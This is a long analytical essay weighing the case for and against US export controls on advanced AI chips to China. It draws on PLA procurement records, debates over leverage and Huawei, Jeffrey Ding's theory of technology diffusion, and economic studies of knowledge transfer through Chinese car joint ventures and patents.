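*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of notices in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) invited bids for AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. The three researchers, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found requests for software to combine data from many sensors, help commanders make decisions and choose targets. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) adds satellite-targeting algorithms, deepfake tools and underwater sensors that might track American submarines. Bresnick writes that Chinese strategists distrust their own inexperienced officers, and the PLA may hope that software will make up for their inexperience. Many of the contracts were small and had short deadlines, which suggests that the PLA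 is testing what works at low cost.

Bresnick concedes that some of this, particularly object-recognition software, does not necessarily need advanced chips. But training and running large language models requires them, and he thinks combining many streams of sensor data does too. Feith also worries about intelligence work, since AI could let a government track individuals through their voices, locations, purchases and medical records.

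Both law and policy link Chinese companies to the PLA. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation to support state intelligence work. Under "military-civil fusion", which Xi made a national strategy in 2015, the government encourages the armed forces and civilian industry to share technology, people and facilities. Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, has written in *Foreign Affairs* that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms". *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank IAPS, concludes that the United States cannot separate civilian chip buyers from the military and can hardly check who uses a chip once it is in China.

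Sullivan's version is probably too strong. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that state-owned companies still lead in selling AI to the PLA and that smaller, newer suppliers still face barriers. Those barriers would not exist if civilian breakthroughs simply flowed to the army. But the study also found that these suppliers already play a substantial part, though it could not tell whether the fusion policy was the reason. The case for restriction can rest on this weaker claim, because the PLA does not need special powers over a company whose products it can buy.

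### What the procurement records show

In June 2026 several news outlets reported that the Chinese military had been seeking Nvidia chips despite the export controls. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) mentions "hundreds of cases". That figure comes from *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), a report from the corporate data firm WireScreen. Costello reviewed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found over 540 that named a specific AI chip.

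A procurement record shows that a buyer wanted a chip, or at most that a supplier agreed to provide it. *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WireScreen's press release for the report, makes a stronger claim in its title. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* is more careful, noting that the records do not indicate whether restricted items ever reached the military. In 2022, for example, the Chinese supplier Sitonholy won a bid to provide accelerators to a PLA cyber unit for about $117,000, but it is not publicly known whether the company delivered them.

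The records also do not all involve banned chips. The most common model, with 177 records, was the A100, the H100's predecessor, which the United States did not restrict until autumn 2022. Another 70 records named the A800, one of the slowed-down chips that Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023. The 58 records for the H100 are the strongest evidence, because the United States has restricted that chip since its release.

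Some of the requests are hard to explain as office computing. WireScreen found a cyber unit that wanted servers with A100-class chips to run a password-cracking program. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 CSET paper by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025. The laboratory wanted to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, roughly how an object appears to radar and heat sensors.

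But the quantities in these documents are small. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, a group that investigates illicit networks, counts at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 a chip. The largest contract in WireScreen's records, a $55 million computing cluster for the military's National University of Defense Technology, would buy about 1,800 chips at that price if all the money went on chips. A leading AI lab uses many times more. Nvidia told The Wire China that it was silly to think the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", and that China had millions of its own chips to spare.

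The PLA keeps asking for these chips in its tenders, even if Nvidia is right that it could manage without them. McFaul and Bresnick say that they cannot tell how many American chips the PLA uses and that many of the tenders require Chinese technology. Reuters found patents in which military-linked institutes described using restricted Nvidia chips, but could not establish whether the institutes had bought them before the ban. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) identified 23 Chinese partners of Nvidia that had won bids to supply military-linked buyers, though some of the deals may not have included Nvidia products. WireScreen does not claim that Nvidia knew about the purchases it found.

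This evidence supports the claim that American chips are useful to the Chinese military. It gives much weaker support for trying to deny the military those chips, because smugglers can deliver a few dozen at a time. Costello finds that the controls led to failed tenders, shortages and higher costs, but did not cut the PLA off. CSET's earlier brief found the PLA ordering American-designed chips even before the October 2022 rules, and warned that an embargo on AI chips to China could prove counterproductive.

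Denying China chips is more likely to hold back the models that Chinese companies train, because training takes large numbers of chips. McFaul and Bresnick found PLA units asking for systems built on DeepSeek's models to analyse flight paths, direct groups of unmanned vehicles and practise cyberattacks. DeepSeek trained those models on Nvidia chips, but they are open-weight, so a military unit can download them for free, as it can American open-weight models. Holding DeepSeek back therefore hurts the PLA only if it cannot get an equally good model elsewhere.

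### Weaponized interdependence

The idea that trade links can serve as weapons owes much to *Weaponised Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Liberal theorists had tended to expect globalisation to make countries depend on each other, so that any country that bullied the rest would also hurt itself. *Weaponised Interdependence* argues that global networks grow unevenly. Newcomers tend to connect to whatever already has the most connections, and eventually a few hubs handle most of the traffic.

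A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and may also be able to cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call the first power the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could observe every inmate, and the second the chokepoint effect. To use either, a government needs legal power over the hub and domestic institutions able to exercise it. The United States and its allies had both for SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, so together they could spy on its users and shut countries out. The United States could spy over the internet without its allies' help, but it had no institution for disconnecting another country.

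The article hardly mentions chips, but its argument fits them well. The foreign direct product rule gives Washington legal power over factories in Taiwan, and BIS is the institution that uses it. The need for allies also fits the argument. Feith considers chipmaking tools perhaps the most important thing to control, because they would let China make its own chips in the future, while buying chips gives it computing power now. He complains that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China tools, parts and servicing that American firms are barred from selling.

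Farrell and Newman explained coercion but did not recommend it. They thought hubs were hard to dislodge in the short to medium term but might change later, which suits a policy of delay better than one of permanent denial. By 2025 they were arguing that the United States was no longer the only country with chokepoints, as Farrell relates in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published in Programmable Mutter.

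McGuire expects the chip chokepoints to last. He admits that China has learned to make almost everything else, but in Schneider's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a ChinaTalk interview, he says it could conceivably make everything on earth for itself except an EUV machine. His best example is Huawei, which in 2019 designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world and had TSMC make it. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, and McGuire says its next AI chip did not come until 2024 and was substantially worse. The obvious explanation is the loss of TSMC's manufacturing, since Huawei's engineers still knew how to design chips.

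Jordan Schneider, the host, adds that Chinese makers of solar panels and electric cars faced half-hearted Western competition, while Chinese chipmakers have to catch up with Nvidia and TSMC, which have enormous funding and improve every year. People disagree about how far behind Chinese chipmakers are, but few on either side think they can replace ASML yet.

### As large a lead as possible

The United States used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead, so it allowed older products to be sold abroad as newer ones replaced them. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*, Sullivan (2022) called this a "sliding scale" and replaced it, for advanced chips, with the goal of keeping as large a lead as possible. The October 2022 controls followed three weeks later.

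The change to a fixed limit makes a large difference over time. Suppose Nvidia's best chips keep doubling in speed every 1.43 years. If China may always buy four-year-old chips, the best American chip will always be about seven times as fast as the best one on sale to China. If officials instead fix the limit at today's level, the gap will be sevenfold after four years and 48-fold after eight. McGuire says the 2022 rules set the limit at the A100, a chip from 2020.

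A fixed limit is also harder to lobby against. In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire objects to a rule that lets American firms sell whatever is slightly better than the best Chinese chip, because it rewards them for exaggerating how good Chinese chips are. He thinks Nvidia has been doing this. When Trump announced the H200 sales, McGuire calculated that three million of the chips would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. The approvals released so far cover less than a third of that number, and few of the chips have arrived.

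Sullivan's speech also called for more research money, more foreign talent and closer work with allies, because he did not expect restrictions alone to be enough. After seeing Russia reduced to putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment, he said export controls could weaken an adversary on the battlefield over time, as well as prevent technology leaks.

### What a year or two is worth

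Amodei gives the most ambitious account of what the lead would achieve. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China could also get the chips, he thought, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead because it could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. He says he wants to deny China military dominance, not the medical or scientific benefits of AI.

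A lead of a year matters a lot if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose a lab needs twelve months for its next big improvement, and each improvement doubles the speed of its research. The second improvement then takes six months, and the third takes three. A follower that starts a year late begins the first improvement just as the leader finishes it. Nine months later, the leader has made three improvements and the follower is still working on its first. The follower stays twelve months behind, but the leader can do far more in those months than it could at a steady pace. Real research would probably accelerate less neatly, since experiments take time and chips however clever the researcher is. The follower can also catch up by copying. Feith accuses Chinese labs of doing this through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

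The same one-year lead is worth much less if the advantage comes from using AI across a whole economy. Suppose the leader's companies and army units adopt it at an even pace over twenty years. A one-year head start then puts the leader five percentage points ahead in adoption. If the follower needs only fifteen years to complete adoption, it overtakes the leader four years after the leader began. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers have usually gained from new technology through this slower spread across the economy.

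McGuire accepts much of this. If the United States is a year ahead in AI but takes a year to build it into its weapons, while China does so at once, "then it's a tie", he told Lindsay. He thinks slow military purchasing could be America's critical weakness.

The value of the lead is the weakest of the five claims because it depends on a forecast about AI that nobody can check in advance. Amodei himself says it is unclear whether an American monopoly would last. McGuire defends the claim by arguing that the better system might simply win some contests, such as when one AI attacks a computer network that another defends. Bresnick makes a more modest case, calling export controls "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time". He says the Pentagon should use that time to protect its forces against Chinese surveillance and learn to use AI itself. Such a delay can be useful even if AI never accelerates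 its own development, provided the Pentagon makes these preparations.

McGuire also treats denial as insurance. The United States has a large advantage in chips, he argues, and there is "no strategic rationale for giving it away". That is persuasive if denial does little harm to US interests. Daniel Castro, who heads a technology policy institute with corporate supporters, agrees that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use worse chips. But he thinks they are also giving Huawei the protected market it needs to become a stronger competitor, in which case the United States is trading a longer lead for a shorter one.

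## The case that decoupling is a mistake

Critics of the restrictions disagree with one another as well as with McGuire and Amodei. Some want China to keep buying American chips so that Washington can cut off the supply later, when it matters more. Others mainly want American companies to keep the revenue from those sales. Jeffrey Ding, who teaches political science at George Washington University, thinks both governments worry too much about who invents a technology and too little about who uses it.

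### Saving the threat for later

Three months after the October 2022 rules came out, Foreign Policy's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023) argued that the Biden administration was using up an advantage it should have saved. Washington can cut China off only as long as China buys American chips rather than making its own. The essay proposed keeping China dependent and withholding chips only when necessary. That same month, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, described the controls as a bet that holding China back now was worth more than keeping leverage for later.

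Huawei is the main precedent for using China's dependence on American technology as leverage. Paul Scharre, a CNAS vice president, writes in *To Stay Ahead of China in AI* that Huawei relied on chips from factories that used American technology, so Washington could cripple its worldwide 5G business in 2020 by cutting off its supply. Scharre would keep selling chips to Chinese commercial companies but refuse military buyers and human rights abusers. This would require officials to tell the buyers apart, which the think tank IAPS says they cannot do.

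Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for a similar policy for different reasons, though he had an obvious commercial interest because Nvidia would have made the sales. In May 2025, according to SpaceDaily's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025), he said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent since Biden took office. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that half of the world's AI developers are in China and that the United States should not give them up. Developers who use Nvidia's chips generally rely on its programming software, CUDA, and moving to other chips takes a lot of work. Huang fears that Chinese labs will tune their open-weight models for Huawei's chips instead, and that customers in the Middle East and poorer countries will then buy Huawei's chips to run them.

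Huang's argument is hard to reconcile with the argument about leverage. He also told Patel that China already has plenty of chips and so much energy that it can make up for slower chips by running more of them. If he is right, a cut-off would do little damage. Any Chinese customer who reads the *Foreign Policy* essay also has a good reason to leave Nvidia, because the essay more or less says that Washington should cut them off one day.

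### When the threat would work

Selling chips to China could give Washington leverage even though the chips keep working after the sale, because a buyer that is growing quickly still needs the next shipment. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* disputes this leverage by comparing chips to generators, whose manufacturer cannot control what they power, whereas a utility company can turn off the electricity. But suppose Chinese companies buy 100,000 American chips in one year and double their purchases every year after that. After four years they have 1.5 million. If Washington then stops the sales, they stay at 1.5 million instead of reaching 3.1 million after one more year and 6.3 million after two. The threat of a cutoff would have real force, provided China could not make up the shortfall itself. The drawback is that China would already have the first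 1.5 million chips, which an immediate ban would have kept out.

Beijing would have to believe both the threat of a cut-off and the promise that sales will continue as long as China behaves. The restrictions on Huawei made the threat credible, but the promise is much harder to believe because the October 2022 rules applied to every Chinese buyer, whatever it had done. In April 2025 Washington even stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. A customer who expects to lose its supply anyway has no reason to behave better and a strong reason to look for another supplier. Bresnick, who favours strict controls, says China knows that a cut-off could come at any time, so temporarily pausing the restrictions will not make Beijing stop supporting its own chipmakers.

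The dependence also has to last. Just Security points out that Google DeepMind made its early breakthroughs on Nvidia chips and now trains its Gemini models on Google's own, while Anthropic has moved most of its computing to Amazon's and Google's chips. Neither had a government telling it to leave Nvidia, as Chinese labs increasingly do. Patel raised a similar objection with Huang, adding that Tesla's and Apple's strong sales in China had not stopped Chinese companies from making their own electric cars and phones. "We are not a car," Huang replied. He has a point, because switching chips is much harder for a software team than switching car brands is for a driver, but large companies have already shown they can do it.

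Beijing has also limited how dependent Chinese companies may become. James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent needed Chinese import licences as well as American ones. Each company's American allowance was reportedly up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. The leverage argument would have been much stronger before October 2022, while Chinese companies could still assume Nvidia would keep supplying them.

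The United States may still have a smaller form of leverage. Commenting on Trump's decision to allow H200 sales, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the number of chips sold mattered more than the decision itself. Selling millions could change the course of the AI race, but the United States could instead sell limited batches and use each one as leverage. China would then have few chips to stockpile, though Washington could hardly expect large concessions for a small batch.

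### Whether selling chips holds Huawei back

The other part of the leverage argument is that American chip sales slow Chinese chipmakers. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a shortage of American chips gives Huawei a larger market and more reason to invest. It adds that Huawei's huge base of phones and other devices outside the United States would make it an attractive supplier of data-centre chips if its chips were nearly as good as Nvidia's.

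Selling chips to China is unlikely to change the government's mind about building a domestic chip industry, since it set up a national fund for that purpose in 2014, years before the main American controls. But American sales can affect what Chinese companies buy. If ByteDance can get Nvidia chips, Huawei loses some revenue and a demanding customer that would have helped it find faults in its own chips.

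How much Huawei loses to Nvidia's exports depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Suppose it can make one million a year, Chinese companies want three million of similar quality, and Nvidia sells them one million. Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China ends up with two million chips instead of one million. Nvidia's sales start to displace Huawei's only when Chinese production gets close to Chinese demand. Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips and that China's industry had spare capacity. Patel cited estimates that China could produce only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States had. If those estimates are closer to the truth, exports mostly add to China's total supply of chips for now.

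Even while selling every chip it makes, Huawei could improve more slowly if its best potential customers kept working with Nvidia. But the case for selling Nvidia chips to China should get stronger as Chinese production grows, so a sensible policy would limit sales now and allow more later. That policy would give Nvidia a reason to exaggerate how much Huawei can make, which McGuire already accuses it of doing.

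### Lost sales and research

Chip companies pay for research largely out of sales. The Internet Governance Project argues that restrictions therefore weaken the research and hiring that put American companies ahead. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that companies help fund, promotes Castro's conclusion that policy should focus on innovation and investment rather than solely on restricting chips.

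Suppose an American company sells $100 billion of chips a year, $20 billion of them in China, and spends 15 per cent of its revenue on research. If it loses the Chinese sales and keeps the same ratio, its research budget falls from $15 billion to $12 billion. If a Chinese competitor that also spends 15 per cent of its revenue on research picks up those sales, its research budget rises by $3 billion.

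But this argument assumes that the American company has no other buyer. Nvidia has recently had more orders than it could fill, so it can sell the chips barred from China to other customers. The argument is stronger for companies that make chipmaking tools, which have few possible customers. A machine for a new Chinese factory may have no other buyer. Paul Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, expects the controls to cripple American toolmakers. Triolo advises companies on China at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, so his clients may well have money at stake.

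### Ding's history of great powers

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that one country overtakes another economically more by spreading a general-purpose technology widely than by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industry. The usual explanation is dominance of that industry, which political scientists call the leading sector. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, has uses in most industries and combines well with other inventions. It raises productivity only after many industries have learned to use it, which can take decades, and by then the inventors have usually lost their monopoly.

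*The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding 2024), an article adapted from the book, starts with Britain between about 1780 and 1840. Ding sides with economic historians who give more weight to the use of iron machinery across many industries than to the cotton-spinning inventions, such as the spinning jenny, that popular accounts credit. Britain's rivals were better at training elite scientists and engineers, but Britain had mechanics' institutes that taught applied mechanics to a much broader group of people.

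The United States overtook Britain between about 1870 and 1914, although it did not make the most sophisticated machines and its best students went to Germany. American companies used machine tools in almost every branch of industry, and by 1907 their factories had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German ones. Germany led in chemicals, but American universities trained chemical engineers who could apply the same basic processes to glass, paper and oil.

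Ding uses Japan as a counterexample to the leading-sector theory. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, so according to the theory, Japan should have taken over economic leadership. Ding argues that it did not because computers spread further through the American economy. In all these cases, he thinks the winner had "skill infrastructure", meaning schools and training that produced large numbers of competent engineers.

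By this standard, Ding thinks the United States is well ahead of China. He cites an index of access to information technology that ranks China 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. He counts 159 American universities with at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference, and only 29 Chinese ones. In an interview with Johanna Costigan, he adds that Chinese companies and universities rarely write AI papers together, partly because government institutes do so much of the research. Both measures are rough, since the university count treats a university with one such researcher the same as one with a hundred, and neither measure shows how many engineers each country trains.

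Other scholars have tested the theory in a roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Drezner finds the history persuasive but doubts that policymakers can use it, because nobody can reliably recognise a general-purpose technology in advance. David Kang says Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because it had only about a third of the population. Ding replies that the share was about half, and that in the early 1990s Japan reached 85 per cent of American output per head and 71 per cent of total output. These two figures must be measured differently, because half the population at 85 per cent of the output per head would produce only about 43 per cent of the total. Japan is therefore a reasonable test of who leads in productivity, Ding's main concern, but a poor test of who becomes the greater power. China,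 with four times as many people as the United States, could have the larger economy at little more than a quarter of American output per head.

Ding concludes that Washington is wasting effort on chip controls and visa denials, since no country has monopolised a foundational technology. But his theory does not settle whether to sell China chips. Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his testimony was mainly about economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. He does expect AI's main military effects to take decades, as those of electricity did. But if Amodei is right that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years, those effects may come sooner. Two of the roundtable's reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, ask whether AI might be an exception because it could drive its own spread.

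Spreading AI through an economy also takes chips, since every use of a model needs computing power. Triolo notes that China wants to integrate AI into 90 per cent of its economy by 2030, and he thinks it can do much of this with larger numbers of weaker chips. If he is wrong about the weaker chips, the controls slow adoption as well as research, and someone could accept all of Ding's history and still support the controls for that reason. But slowing the whole Chinese economy, which Triolo says the controls appear to do, is a much broader aim than keeping chips away from the army.

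### Why the yard keeps growing

Triolo argues that a "small yard" of restricted technologies does not stay small, partly because officials set fixed technical limits while the industry keeps advancing. The October 2022 rules treated 16- and 14-nanometre processors as advanced when the leading factories were already making 7- and 5-nanometre ones. AI chips also improve so quickly that a fixed limit soon covers chips far behind the best.

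Officials also add rules when companies adapt. Washington began with chips for training the largest models and later restricted the H20, which is much better suited to running finished models than to training them. Controls on chips led to controls on the machines that make them, and then on more of the companies that supply those machines. BIS has added over a thousand Chinese firms to the Entity List since 2022, by Triolo's count.

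Some of this growth is intentional. Sullivan wanted as large a lead as possible, and a fixed limit widens the gap each year. Closing a workaround also serves the original aim. Triolo's better example is memory chips. The 2022 rules covered factories that made the more advanced kinds of flash memory, which stores photos and files in phones and laptops. He says Japan and South Korea never agreed that memory belonged under such controls. His complaint seems fair for flash memory but is weaker for working memory, the kind used in HBM.

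The scope of the controls can also shrink, as it did when Washington allowed H200 sales and repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. But the Internet Governance Project lists five bills in Congress that would tighten controls, including one on cloud services and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking supplies. It cites a Reuters report that Micron, the largest American memory maker, has pushed for the act. Nvidia can gain from looser controls, but Micron can gain from tighter ones because its Chinese competitors need chipmaking supplies.

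Triolo also complains that nobody weighed costs against benefits before the October 2022 rules. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, says Washington has not made clear whether it wants to slow China, compete with it or make the United States resilient. Without a clear goal, officials cannot decide when they have restricted enough technologies.

### What the critics would do instead

In its 2023 criticism, CNAS wanted Washington to concentrate on the most important chokepoints and get other producing countries to join. The narrowest version of this would control chipmaking tools and let China buy the chips. This fits the leverage argument well, because China will depend on Nvidia only until it can make comparable chips, and good tools would help it do so. Feith, who wants to restrict both, also considers tools perhaps the most important thing to control. But the critics disagree about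 tools. Triolo would loosen the controls on them and lift those on memory entirely. He argues that every Chinese factory that cannot buy American machines becomes a place for Chinese toolmakers to improve theirs.

Several critics would sell China older or weaker chips. Brookings favours "highly capable (though not the most capable)" ones, and Triolo proposes a sliding scale that officials would update regularly with advice from industry. But an older chip can still be a large improvement for the buyer. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) calls the H200 a significant step up from what China can get at home. Quantity matters too, since three million chips at a third of the speed provide about as much raw computing power as one million of the best. A limit on quantity would address this, and it could appeal to supporters of controls who worry more about China's total computing power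 than about any single chip.

Renting out chips is another way to keep some control. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argues that renting would let the United States keep its advantage permanently, and Just Security also prefers renting to selling. The owner of a data centre can end a customer's access, which the seller of a chip cannot do. Chinese companies seem willing to accept that risk. The Internet Governance Project cites a Reuters report that ByteDance was working with a cloud company in Malaysia on a project with about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, a newer model than the H200. But renting still lets Chinese labs train better models in the meantime, and the rule BIS introduced this November restricts this kind of access.

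The least controversial proposals concern what the United States does at home. Ding wants more support for community colleges, for centres that test new technology for companies, and for specialists who help small manufacturers adopt it. Scharre adds immigration, reporting that over half of China's best AI undergraduates go to the United States for graduate study, and that more than 90 per cent of the Chinese undergraduates who go there for a doctorate stay afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment's *Decoupling Highlights*, which summarises Bateman's 2022 report, recommends making such domestic measures, which it calls "offense", the main focus, and adjusting the existing restrictions without greatly adding to them.

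A supporter of controls could accept almost all of this. Sullivan asked for more research money and foreign talent in the same speech in which he called for the largest possible lead, and McGuire worries about how slowly the American military adopts AI. Some hawks have also changed their position on chips. In *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, Jason Hsu of the conservative Hudson Institute argues that denying China individual chips matters less strategically than it once did. He would rather Washington focused on data centres, electricity and how fast the country can put AI to use.

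## How much China's progress depends on foreign knowledge

Hawks and their critics both make assumptions about how much Chinese companies depend on foreign know-how, and both argue mostly from individual cases, such as Apple's glass or Kawasaki's trains. A case can show that a transfer happened, but not how much of China's progress came from it. Several groups of economists have tried to measure this using data on car faults, patent wording and patent citations.

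### What Chinese carmakers learned from their partners

*Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) studies the rule that required foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with Chinese firms, and tests whether a Chinese carmaker learned more from its foreign partner than other Chinese carmakers did.

Chinese carmakers with foreign partners had no cars of their own on sale before those partnerships, so there is no earlier quality record to compare with. Comparing them with Chinese carmakers that never had a partner is not much better, because the firms with partners were all state-owned and started out worse. In 2001–2003 their own-brand cars had 485 faults per 100 vehicles, against 348 for Chinese firms without partners and 276 for the joint ventures. By 2014 the figures were 123, 133 and 95. The firms with partners improved most,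 but they also had the most room to improve, and the state may have helped them in other ways.

So the four economists looked at each car's particular strengths rather than its overall quality. BMW's joint venture with the Chinese carmaker Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with FAW makes cars that use little fuel. If know-how passes between partners, Brilliance's own cars should have unusually good engines for their overall quality, and FAW's should be unusually economical. The data came from J.D. Power, a market research firm that surveyed roughly 100 owners of each model every year and scored the cars on nineteen aspects of quality.

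Suppose the average Chinese car of a certain class has 20 engine faults and 10 interior faults per 100 vehicles, and Brilliance's has 19 and 13. Brilliance's car averages one more fault per category. After adjusting for that, its engine is two faults better than expected and its interior two faults worse. Bai and colleagues checked whether these relative strengths matched those of the partner's joint venture. A subsidy that improved the whole car equally would not affect the result, because it would not change the car's relative strengths.

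The strengths matched, but not closely. About 10 per cent of a joint venture's particular strengths showed up in its Chinese partner's own cars of the same class, compared with about 58 per cent shared between two models from the same joint venture. Learning was clear only in ventures more than ten years old, and there was no sign of it in those formed after 2000.

Other explanations fit the data less well. Partners might have chosen each other because they had the same strengths, but many of the big joint ventures date from the 1980s and 1990s, when the Chinese partners made few passenger cars. Buyers might have rated Brilliance's engines highly because they knew of its partnership with BMW, but the pattern was no stronger for the partnerships that more buyers recognised. The Chinese partners also did not simply buy the technology from the ventures, since only 27 of the industry's 10,626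 patent transfers and licences came from a joint venture.

Much of the know-how seems to have moved with workers who changed jobs. Among LinkedIn users who left a joint venture for a Chinese carmaker, 27 per cent went to the venture's Chinese partner, about three times the share expected by chance. Bai and colleagues estimate that worker moves account for 34 per cent of the learning and shared parts suppliers for 14 per cent. These estimates are rough because LinkedIn covers only some of the workforce, and a firm already learning from its partner may have hired more of the partner's staff for that reason.

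The study's main result is that ownership ties account for 8.3 per cent of the quality improvement in the partners' own cars between 2001 and 2014. This share excludes any gains that carmakers without partners also made. The partners' cars had 498 faults per 100 vehicles in 2001 and 375 fewer by 2014. Joint-venture cars averaged 179 over the period, 319 fewer than the partners' cars had in 2001. If ownership ties closed 9.8 per cent of that gap, they removed about 31 faults per 100 vehicles, or 8.3 per cent of the 375. The estimate assumes that general quality passes between partners at the same rate as particular strengths, which nobody has tested.

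### Why 8.3 per cent is not the whole foreign contribution

The 8.3 per cent figure covers only the extra improvement that foreign carmakers' Chinese partners made over other Chinese brands, so the study does not show how much of the rest China achieved on its own. If the foreign companies' presence in China had removed 200 faults from every Chinese brand's cars and another 31 from their partners' cars, the method would detect only the 31.

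The part the study misses could be large. If 27 per cent of the workers who left for Chinese carmakers joined the venture's partner, the other 73 per cent took their training to other Chinese firms. The ventures' parts suppliers could also sell to Geely, which had no foreign partner. The study measures faults and owners' satisfaction, so it leaves out most savings in production cost. It also covers only transfer through joint ventures, so it would not count the training Apple gave its suppliers without one.

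The figure is more useful as a test of the joint-venture rule. In a summary for Harvard, Duarte argues that such modest gains cast doubt on whether long-term competitiveness requires forced partnerships. That seems right about the rule, since foreign carmakers might have trained nearly as many Chinese workers in factories they owned outright, and might have brought better technology if they had worried less about a partner copying it. China lifted its limit on foreign ownership of carmakers in 2022, and Bai and colleagues expect the change to do little harm to Chinese brands, which had nearly caught up by 2014.

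The forced partnerships that the United States complained about under Section 301 did transfer knowledge to China, but possibly only a small part of the total. Most of the rest would have come through hiring and buying parts, which American negotiators could hardly ask China to ban.

### Whose science Chinese patents use

The car study covers a mature industry, and its data end in 2014. A newer study, *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026), covers all Chinese invention. It traces the scientific ideas in Chinese patents to the countries whose researchers publish on them. It matches phrases rather than using the patents' own citations, which favour papers in Chinese and are patchy before 2010.

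They searched English machine translations of the patents' titles and abstracts for 27 million scientific phrases that first appeared in papers after 1900. Then they looked for earlier papers with the same phrases, which linked 6.4 million patents to 38 million papers. If a phrase in a patent appears in 100 earlier papers, 40 of them Chinese and 20 American, China gets 40 per cent of the credit for it and the United States 20 per cent.

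By this measure, China's share of the science behind its own patents rose from 1 per cent in 2000 to 26 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 32 to 17 per cent. China overtook the United States in 2021. By 2025, Chinese patents in semiconductors and AI also drew more on Chinese papers than on American ones, though those in biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing still drew slightly more on American papers. This falls short of self-reliance, since about three-quarters of the science still came from outside China, and more than half came from neither country.

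The credit also goes to whoever writes papers about an idea, not to whoever had it, so a country can raise its share just by publishing more. Chen and Esposito therefore ran a separate test, which credits each phrase to the country where it first appeared in a paper. The results for 2025 depend heavily on the age of the idea:

| Ideas in Chinese patents of 2025 | First published in the US | First published in China |
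|---|---|---|
| More than ten years old | 41% | 3% |
| Up to ten years old | 12% | 46% |

In 2000 the figures for new ideas were 21 per cent for the United States and 7 per cent for China, an order that has since reversed. The figures for old ideas have hardly changed, and most of the ideas are old, typically by about four decades. China's rising share therefore comes mainly from Chinese scientists writing many papers about ideas that began abroad. Chen and Esposito accept this, and say that truly home-grown Chinese innovation is much further off.

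The origin of an idea may matter little to an engineer who wants to use it now. Chen and Esposito give the example of a copper-based battery material. Its design relied on the concept of layered oxides, which had reached China decades earlier, and on a new discovery about copper by scientists in Beijing. American restrictions on sharing science would have come too late to stop the material's development.

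### What phrase matching can miss

A shared phrase does not prove that an inventor read the papers, or needed them. But Arts and Melluso, in *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, compared US patents with a survey of company laboratories and found more scientific phrases in the patents of labs whose managers said they relied on public research. This is decent evidence that the phrases reflect some real reliance on research, at least in the United States.

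But a lot of know-how never gets into a paper. Arts and Melluso found that 43 per cent of the phrases that occur in both papers and US patents appeared in a patent first. For example, the American company Immunex introduced the immune protein interleukin-7 in a patent it filed in 1988. Researchers who look only at papers will credit such an idea to whoever first wrote a paper on it. They will also miss the unwritten skills that foreign companies taught in China.

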